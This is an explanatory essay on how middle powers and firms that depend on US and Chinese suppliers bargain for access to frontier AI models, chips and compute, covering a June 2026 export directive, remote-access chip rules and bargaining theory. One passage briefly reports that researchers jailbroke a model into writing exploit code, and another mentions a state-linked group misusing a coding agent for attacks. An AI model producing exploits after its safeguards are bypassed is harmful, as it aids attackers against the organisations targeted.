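# Bargaining for access to frontier AI from a position of dependence

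## Who depends on whom for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China make them, and almost every other government and firm gets access as a customer. A dependent partner is a customer that cannot easily replace what it buys. The supplier is whoever controls the technology, including a government that can legally order its companies to stop selling. Dependent allies have bargained before over access to weapons and satellite navigation, among other things, and they now bargain over access to AI models and compute, the chips and data centres that train and run those models.

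When a government buys access to a model, its staff send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the government never holds the model itself. In June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

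Japan has instead backed the purchase of chips to build its own models. A state agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, selected Noetra, a venture with 44 companies and organisations as investors, to develop models for robots and industrial machines. Noetra's planned cluster needs about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), those processors leave the project exposed to US jurisdiction, even if its data and factories are Japanese.

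Companies depend on each other too, sometimes on direct competitors. According to *AI Chip Owners*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Anthropic rents most of its compute, primarily from Amazon and Google. It has also rented capacity from SpaceX. Google and SpaceX both run frontier laboratories that compete with Anthropic. A company that rents from a competitor can have more compute than that competitor's own laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 Anthropic had the use of the equivalent of about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 615,000 for SpaceX's laboratory.

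### The layers of dependence

These buyers depend on their suppliers for different things. The full list is models, weights, chips, cloud services, capital, and early access for safety testing.

All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States and China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using the looser category of "notable" models, South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, credits the United States with 59 in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. So more countries can build a good model than a leading one. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, place both firms below the frontier on estimated training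 compute. France and Canada are therefore middle powers in the sense used here, meaning advanced or influential states, other than the United States and China, that do not control a leading frontier developer.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell only access to the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, which requires a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in these models.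 A state that turns to open weights to escape American control can keep the models it has downloaded, but it depends on Chinese developers to publish new ones and on Beijing to allow it.

The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to a commonly cited figure, but neither produces the hardware alone. Both rely on Taiwanese factories and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines for advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. A production step like this is a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that they can stop or slow everyone downstream by withholding what they make.

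Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The dataset misses some owners, so the exact share is less certain than the increase. Most of these companies rent capacity to others, and Google, the largest owner in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, is also a leading model developer. Buyers can still rent compute outside the laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. Their share may rise sharply within a few years,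 which would leave later buyers with less to choose from.

The gap in investment is even wider. Private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Brookings expects capital spending by the same five American companies to exceed $700 billion in 2026. The European Union's tender for AI "gigafactories", which opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion more from investors. Mistral, the closest Europe has to an AI champion, increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

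Early access for safety testing works differently because the party seeking it is a regulator or a security agency, which often pays nothing. Its testers want to examine a model before public release, preferably with the safeguards off, to learn what the model could do if misused. Only the developer can arrange this for a closed model, so testers depend on the same few companies as other users do. Few governments can require developers to grant this access. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that, outside the EU, none imposes a binding evaluation duty on the companies that build the models. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings.

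Spending to reduce dependence at one layer often shifts it to another. For example, a government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud company usually equips it with American chips. About seventy per cent of the national AI projects in the think tank's index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Sharing, withholding and forgoing

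A negotiation over any of these layers can have three outcomes. The supplier may share a technology under agreed conditions. Either side may withhold something the other needs. Or the dependent partner may give up a programme of its own or a rival supplier's product, usually in return for something else.

Real agreements combine shared access, forgone partnerships and the possibility of withholding. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus with access to American chips. In exchange, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Washington's ability to withhold the chips was the reason for both the access deal and the limits.

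Dependent partners can also withhold what they supply. The American industry needs lithography systems, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings advises against using these goods to apply pressure, arguing that this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

### Where bargaining power comes from

The standard account of why one side's need gives the other power comes from Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and Interdependence* (first published in 1977). They use "interdependence" only for relationships whose disruption would harm both sides. A country that imports all its oil depends on its supplier far more than one that imports furs and perfume of the same value. The harm to the two sides is seldom equal, and this asymmetry gives the less dependent side a source of power over the issue at hand and perhaps over others. Pure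 dependence, where only one side needs the other, is rare. Most relationships fall between that and perfect balance, and this is where political bargaining takes place.

Keohane and Nye also distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a change abroad hurts before anyone has adjusted, and vulnerability is how much it still hurts afterwards. A bank whose programmers stop work on the day a model disappears is sensitive to the loss. If it can move to another model within a month at little expense, it is not very vulnerable, so threats to cut it off have little force. Formal models of bargaining use the same idea, since they start from what each side would have without a deal.

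Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Money and data flow through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can exploit it by watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its place in a network.

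A state that hosts a hub can use it as leverage only if it has legal jurisdiction over the companies that run it and domestic institutions that can give them orders. Farrell and Newman compared two cases. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both monitor other states and exclude them, as long as the allies agreed. On the internet, Washington could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institution that could demand the exclusion of other states. Frontier AI looks closer to the banking case. The hub is a handful of products and the servers they run on, most of them under American jurisdiction, and the June 2026 directive suggests that export control law can serve as the institution Washington lacked in the internet case.

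Scholars disagree about how long such an advantage lasts. Keohane and Nye expected rival hubs to appear and asymmetries to shrink, whereas Farrell and Newman think that large networks produce lasting imbalances. In AI, the rising share of compute held by five companies supports Farrell and Newman, but the evidence from models is less clear. When British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski call the remaining gap real but narrowing, which is roughly what Keohane and Nye would have predicted.

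Allies also have a worry that ordinary trading partners lack. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described a tension between the fear of abandonment, where a partner fails to honour its obligation, and the fear of entrapment, where a partner drags its ally into a quarrel the ally does not share. Moving closer to the partner reduces the fear of abandonment but increases the fear of entrapment.

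In AI, abandonment means losing supply, and entrapment means being drawn into the supplier's rivalry with China. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. According to the draft, signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it, so it is weak evidence of settled policy. But its wording covers far more than Chinese-led bodies, and a middle power could reasonably ask whether it would apply to a purely defensive club of customers.

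According to Snyder's notes, a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Before 1914 France tightened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its tie to Britain by extracting a firmer commitment from London. Snyder explains that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, but needed Britain less than Britain needed France. A supplier of AI therefore has a motive to keep its assurances vague, even if it intends to honour them.

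### Why weaker allies sometimes win

Small allies sometimes get their way with large ones despite needing them more. Robert Keohane's 1971 article "The Big Influence of Small Allies" described how such states influenced the United States by bargaining between governments, working with American agencies that had their own stake in the alliance, and cultivating supporters in American domestic politics. James, in *Influencing the United States*, updates the list fifty years later, dividing the tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and bonding (political and institutional).

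These tactics work because the larger ally also has needs. Snyder distinguished direct dependence, where a state needs its ally's help, from indirect dependence, where it needs to keep the ally from falling to an adversary. Cold War Europe depended directly on American forces, while the United States depended on Europe mainly indirectly, because it had a strong interest in preventing Soviet control of the continent. The American interest in keeping third countries from building on Chinese AI may give those countries similar leverage today, but only while the Chinese alternative is believable.

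Baldwin gave a more general answer in his 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics*. He argued that people are surprised when the strong fail to prevail because they measure power as a total, when it exists only over particular people and on particular issues. The strong party that loses, in his phrase, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker." Power is also harder than money to convert from one use to another.

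For a dependent partner, this means assessing its strength issue by issue. The Netherlands, a small country by most measures, has a large role in lithography. Liu (2026) gives a less obvious example in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*: China is the leading provider of raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon China used.

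American rules already apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the US government may partly control a foreign company's chokepoint. Leverage can also weaken with use. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up domestic producers.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear weapons provide the richest record of allies bargaining over a technology that one of them controls. As with AI, a government decides which allies may have a technology that affects their security, those allies doubt that they can always count on its help, and the supplier can offer access in return for restraint. The record is most useful for understanding promises and how much allies trusted them.

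The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the economics less well. Nuclear weapons were never on general sale, whereas frontier developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and lose money when they turn foreign customers away. This gives those customers some protection, though the June directive showed that a government can override developers' commercial interests.

AI also spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Anyone who steals a model's weights, or gets them from a developer willing to share, can copy them at almost no cost, which is not true of enriched uranium. Catching up without copying also gets cheaper quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that by 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for less than ten million dollars, compared with tens of millions for the original training. They see a closer precedent in the encryption controls of the 1990s, which the United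 States had largely dismantled by 2000 after the knowledge spread anyway. Chips, however, are physical and scarce, and few factories can make them, so the nuclear analogy fits hardware better than software.

AI also has broader uses than nuclear weapons, which a state doesn't need to run its banks or write its software. It may find both harder without good AI models, so forgoing the technology would put it at a disadvantage every working day.

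Finally, private firms make the models. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) lists the dominance of private actors as one of the features that distinguish AI from earlier problems of technology governance. Governments that gave nuclear guarantees controlled the weapons themselves, whereas an AI company answers to its shareholders, its creditors and its home state. A customer that wants a dependable promise may therefore need one from the company and another from the government that can overrule it.

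## Listing what the supplier can cut off

A dependent partner needs a list of what it could lose before it can judge how strong its position is. For each layer of its AI supply, it should write down who can stop the supply, under what law, with how much notice, how long a replacement would take, and what would fail in the meantime. Lawyers can answer the first three questions from statutes and contracts, but only the partner's own engineers can answer the last two, preferably after switching the service off for a day to see what breaks.

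The table below is an inventory for an imagined Malaysian bank in December 2026. Its programmers and fraud analysts use the newest American model remotely. The bank keeps customer accounts on an American company's cloud and answers customer enquiries with a Chinese open-weight model that it runs on its own chips in a local data centre. The replacement times are invented, but the legal entries follow the American measures of 2026.

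| What the bank uses | Who can stop it, and how | Notice | Time to replace | What fails meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest American model | The developer, under its contract; the US Commerce Department, by letter | Possibly none | A day for an older model, a month for a rival's | Code checks and fraud analysis slow down |
| American cloud | The cloud company, under its contract; Washington, by an order to that company | Months under the contract, possibly none under an order | A year | Accounts and payments |
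| New chips | The US Commerce Department, by refusing a licence | The bank needs a licence before each shipment | More than a year | Expansion stops, but installed chips keep working |
| Local data centre | The operator, under its contract | Months | Six months | Staff answer enquiries by hand |
| Chinese open-weight model | The developer or Beijing, by ending new releases | Possibly none | A month | Nothing at first, since the bank keeps its copy |

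A ministry that tests models for safety would add a row for early access, and an AI company would add one for capital.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Before June 2026, the "possibly none" in the first row would have looked alarmist. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in early April but, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, White House officials objected to an expansion that would have brought the number of organisations with access to roughly 120.

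On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

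At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes its main terms. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking it.

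Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would stay available.

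On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

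The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced that day that it had restored access to both models, but according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a set of US organisations had regained Mythos 5. The company was still working with the government on access for its other partners, domestic and international. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* confirmed that week that the EU was still seeking Mythos and had an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. Ordinary foreign customers therefore lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 still had no date for access.

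### A letter in place of a rule

Lawyers call the 12 June order an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, can inform a company that particular exports need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

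Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order also extended to foreigners in the United States because the law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country.

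Applying these powers to a running model was new. Export control law deals most easily with things that pass from one party to another, such as chips or files. Customers of Fable 5 never receive its weights, so an order covering only the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but few customers. To restrict customers, the government had to treat remote use of the model as an export.

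BIS had previously taken the opposite view of cloud software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote access was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought BIS lacked it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using country-specific provisions to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person. A software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

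These doubts give a foreign customer little protection. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, and Anthropic complied within hours even though it disputed the government's reasons. A lawsuit takes months, so the inventory should record how quickly a supplier would obey an order, even one a court might later strike down.

Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the US government. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe mixed results in the lawsuits that followed. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June order. Still, a customer choosing between American developers has reason to consider each developer's relationship with the US government.

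### The government's role in choosing customers

Washington could also limit access without a licensing order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. For a foreign customer, the effect was much the same as a licence requirement, except that the customer had no order to read or challenge.

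In July CNBC reported, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House calls participation voluntary. Both accounts could be true if companies volunteer because they remember what happened to Anthropic, but the public evidence is not enough to show how much choice they have.

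By mid-October the administration had not published its framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A ministry filling in its inventory that month would have had to leave the "under what law" column blank for the most advanced models.

### Chips, from country tiers to customer checks

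The rules for chips are easier to find. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including France, Germany and Japan, could receive advanced chips without the new licences. Most other countries faced quotas on the total computing power they could import, and countries of concern such as China faced the tightest limits. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

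Under this tiered system, an ally could look up its position in advance. The June 2026 directive had no tiers, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Russian bank. BIS had already abandoned the tiered rule on 13 May 2025, though it took another eighteen months to remove the text formally.

BIS announced a new rule on 15 November 2026 and brought it into force four days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes a gap in the controls on China. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could rent time on the same chips in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

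"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. BIS adds together the capacity of linked sites, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work between them.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need American authorisation for chips it already has if it starts renting them to restricted customers. Centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold had 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

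BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting colleagues. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties. In the five named countries, companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporters report the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur without the licence that a Malaysian bank would need for the same chips.

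The November rule revives the legal doubts of June in a new form. BIS once advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. But a data centre operator can read the rule, check its customers against a numerical threshold and send comments until 19 January 2027. Customers for AI models have no comparable rule. The November rule removed the Diffusion rule's entry for model weights from the control list, leaving letters and informal requests as the main American controls on access to models.

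### The security case and the reply

Officials had serious reasons to worry about Mythos. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had already used the company's coding agent in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick acted because officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the new models.

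David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the government had first tried a milder remedy, asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives a more general argument for acting early. A government cannot recall a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean waiting too long.

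Critics replied that the order denied adversaries almost nothing. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and found that all of them could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cyber and technology policy experts also opposed the order in an open letter, as Fortune (2026) reported.

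The critics have the stronger argument about Fable 5, since withholding it could hardly stop an attacker who had Kimi. Their case is weaker for Mythos 5, which lacks many of the safeguards and has abilities that Anthropic calls unmatched. An order covering only Mythos 5 would have addressed much of the security concern without cutting customers off from a general product.

The other complaint concerns allies. Axios reported that the shutdown had stunted cyber capabilities in allied countries, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Nineteen days without Fable 5 probably did limited damage, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But they expect defenders' exposure to grow as models improve. The longer exclusion from Mythos matters more, because it leaves allied defenders without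 the strongest tool while selected American organisations have it.

So far, the evidence that restrictions push customers away is only suggestive. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that use of Chinese open models surged on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models. The surge came in the weeks around the restrictions, but customers were also trying to cut costs. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that limiting access could undermine the American strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

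The inventory depends mainly on which view officials act on next time. If they restrict only models that give an attacker something new, most customers will rarely notice. If they restrict any model with a dangerous capability, almost every future frontier model is at risk. Hoefer expects officials to lean towards the second approach because it is easier to administer, since they need not know what every rival model can already do. A cautious customer should plan for officials to take that approach.

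### Common mistakes in the inventory

The most common mistake is to assume that a local data centre makes the buyer independent. The imagined bank's data centre is in Malaysia and subject to Malaysian law, but the bank needs an American licence to add advanced chips. If the data centre's operator rents enough capacity to Chinese companies without a licence, it could also lose future chip supplies, which would leave the bank with ageing equipment. The bank should ask who the operator's other customers are, and whether its own software would keep working without updates from abroad.

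Counting suppliers instead of governments leads to a similar mistake. A bank with contracts for both Claude and GPT is protected if one company goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but it has much less protection against the US government, which was restricting both developers' newest models on the same day in June. The same applies to a bank that buys one model through two American clouds.

Some inventories record the country where the organisation is based but omit the nationalities of its staff. The June order applied by nationality, so a foreign programmer lost the right to use Fable 5 whether they worked in New York or Paris. The second letter, however, allowed foreign employees of an approved organisation to use Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users'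 nationality. A multinational bank should know which teams would lose access if such an order returned.

A customer can also overstate its exposure. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could still use Claude Opus 4.8, so a team that needed only a competent coding assistant lost little, while a security team that relied on the newest model's particular abilities lost more. Each row should therefore list the task and the weakest model that can do it, since a bank that writes only "AI" in the first column will pay for protection it doesn't need.

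## Estimating what each side loses without a deal

The inventory shows what a dependent partner could lose, but the terms it can get also depend on what the supplier would lose. Each side has a fallback, meaning what it can use or do if supply stops or talks fail. Economists use the two fallbacks to predict how the sides will divide the gains from a deal. The examples that follow use invented numbers in arbitrary units.

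### Splitting the gain from a deal

Suppose a health ministry wants a frontier model for its hospitals. The model would be worth 100 to the ministry, and serving the ministry would be worth 20 to the supplier before any payment, as a foothold in a new market, so the deal is worth 120 in total. Without it, the ministry would run an older open-weight model worth 40, and the supplier would sell the same computing capacity to someone else for a gain of 50. These fallbacks add up to 90, so the deal creates a surplus of 30.

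In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a surplus. He assumed that the two sides leave no value unclaimed, that sides in identical positions gain equally, that the units each side uses to measure value don't matter, and that removing options neither side would have picked doesn't change the result. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

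Here that means the two sides split the surplus equally, gaining 15 each. If the ministry pays 45, it ends up with 55 and the supplier with 65. The product of their gains is 225. If the ministry ended up with 60 instead, the gains would be 20 and 10, and their product only 200. The economist Rasmusen's intuition for equal splits is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

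If the ministry improves its open-weight system until it is worth 60, the surplus shrinks to 10, and an equal split gives the ministry 65 and the supplier 55. The ministry still buys the American model, but its payment falls from 45 to 35, so it gains half of the 20-point improvement. Spending up to 10 on a better fallback is worthwhile even if the ministry never expects to use it.

In general, the partner gets half of the total, plus half of its own fallback, minus half of the supplier's. So lowering the supplier's fallback by ten points helps the partner as much as raising its own by ten.

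### Adding the risk of a cut-off

So far the ministry has assumed that supply will continue once it signs. Suppose instead there is a 20 per cent risk that the supplier later cuts it off, leaving only the fallback. With the weak fallback, the ministry has an 80 per cent chance of 55 and a 20 per cent chance of 40, for an expected result of 52. With the strong fallback, it has an 80 per cent chance of 65 and a 20 per cent chance of 60, for an expected result of 64.

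The better fallback is now worth 12 instead of 10, because it lowers the payment if supply continues and replaces the model if supply stops. At a 50 per cent risk of cut-off, the fallback would be worth 15.

This works only if the fallback is ready when it is needed. If a ministry cites its old system in the talks but then lets it decay until it is worth 10, its expected result is 46. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic's customers had hours at most to prepare.

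### When an alternative changes nothing

Nash's rule leaves out how the talks proceed. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects it to two models in which the sides take turns making offers. In the first they settle to avoid delay, and in the second they settle because talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both models approach Nash's result, provided the analyst uses the right fallback in the formula. The right fallback is what each side has while still talking in the first model, and what each would have after a breakdown in the second.

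Suppose the ministry and the supplier gain nothing while they talk, and the ministry can get its 40 and the supplier its 50 only by leaving for good. If they are equally patient, they split the whole 120 and get 60 each. The ministry can threaten to leave for 40, but the supplier has no reason to believe it, since the ministry does better by staying. Raising the ministry's alternative to 59 would change nothing. If it reached 65, the supplier would have to offer 65 to keep the ministry, and would get 55.

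According to the outside-option principle, an alternative elsewhere affects a deal only if a bargainer would actually take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised economists for routinely treating the best alternative as the fallback in Nash's formula. In *An outside option experiment*, they tested the principle against this conventional approach, and its predictions performed well. Laboratory bargaining differs greatly from a dispute between governments, but the result is a reason to be sceptical of threats to go elsewhere.

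The choice between the models depends on whether a negotiator can use its alternative while talks continue. If a ministry runs an older AI model throughout the negotiation, Nash's formula applies with a fallback of 40. The formula also suits talks that a sudden government order could end, because neither side decides when they break down. The outside-option principle is the better guide for a ministry whose alternative is an exclusive ten-year contract with a Chinese cloud company, because signing it would end negotiations with the American supplier.

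*Digital swing states*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, urges middle powers to build a shared ability to switch to open-weight models or to chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design. It argues that the threat of switching would force the superpowers to offer better terms. Under the outside-option principle, the threat gains the group nothing unless switching would leave it better off than accepting the terms already available. But using the alternative during the talks can help even if it is mediocre, so a government may gain more by running an open model in some hospitals now than by threatening to move every hospital later.

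A supplier can weaken a country's alternatives by demanding exclusivity. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, and three weeks later it became a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation. According to Daily Sabah's *Countries caught between US, China-led AI blocs*, the State Department has since said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision. If Washington also enforced this against countries that use Chinese AI, a partner could take the Chinese offer only by giving up the American one. The Chinese offer would then give the partner less leverage in talks with Washington, even if it were just as good as before.

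Patience also affects the split. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers model, the side that loses less from delay gets more. If a month's delay reduces a deal's value by 2 per cent for the ministry and 1 per cent for the supplier, and the sides can answer each other's offers quickly, the ministry gets 40 of the 120 and the supplier 80. During the talks of June 2026, Anthropic could not sell its two newest models to anyone, while the Commerce Department had no sales to lose. That probably favoured the department, despite the complaints it faced.

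A dependent partner can become more patient by keeping something useful running while it negotiates. It should also avoid starting talks shortly before a contract expires or a hospital system needs replacing, when each week of delay does the most harm.

### Bargaining with a supplier that is getting stronger

Suppose that two years later the supplier's fallback has risen from 50 to 70, while the deal is still worth 120 and the ministry's fallback is still 40. The surplus is now only 10, so the ministry gets 45 instead of 55, although nothing has changed in its own hospitals or data centres.

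Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that serving another customer with a frontier model uses a lot of scarce compute, so a developer that turns away a foreign buyer can sell the same capacity at home. He expects shortages to worsen as models take over more work. If he is right, willing customers will have less bargaining power than they did in the software market, where one more licence cost the seller almost nothing.

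Waiting is not always a mistake, because AI progress may also make the deal itself more valuable. If the total rises from 120 to 160 while the supplier's fallback rises to 70, the ministry gets 65, up from 55. It loses by waiting only if the supplier's fallback rises by more than the combined rise in the total and the ministry's own fallback. A partner that is quickly building a good alternative may prefer to wait, but one whose fallback is stagnant while the supplier's improves should bargain early.

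A post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, takes the case for urgency furthest. It predicts that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States might then produce 99 per cent of world output, a figure meant as an illustration. On that view, middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait. The case for urgency is weaker if several suppliers remain close competitors, but a partner could doubt parts of the forecast and still worry that its leverage will shrink.

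Bargaining early helps only if the terms last. Suppose the supplier promises the ministry 55 a year for both years, keeping 65 for itself. In the second year the supplier's fallback rises to 70, so it would do better with no deal than by honouring this one. If it reopened the terms, it could expect 75, 10 more than under the original deal. It will therefore keep its promise only if it would lose more than 10 in penalties, investment or reputation by breaking it.

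This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when war is destructive and a settlement both would prefer nearly always exists. His two main answers were that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and that they cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. An AI customer that distrusts a supplier's promise may likewise spend heavily on an inferior model of its own, even though a reliable supply agreement would leave both sides better off.

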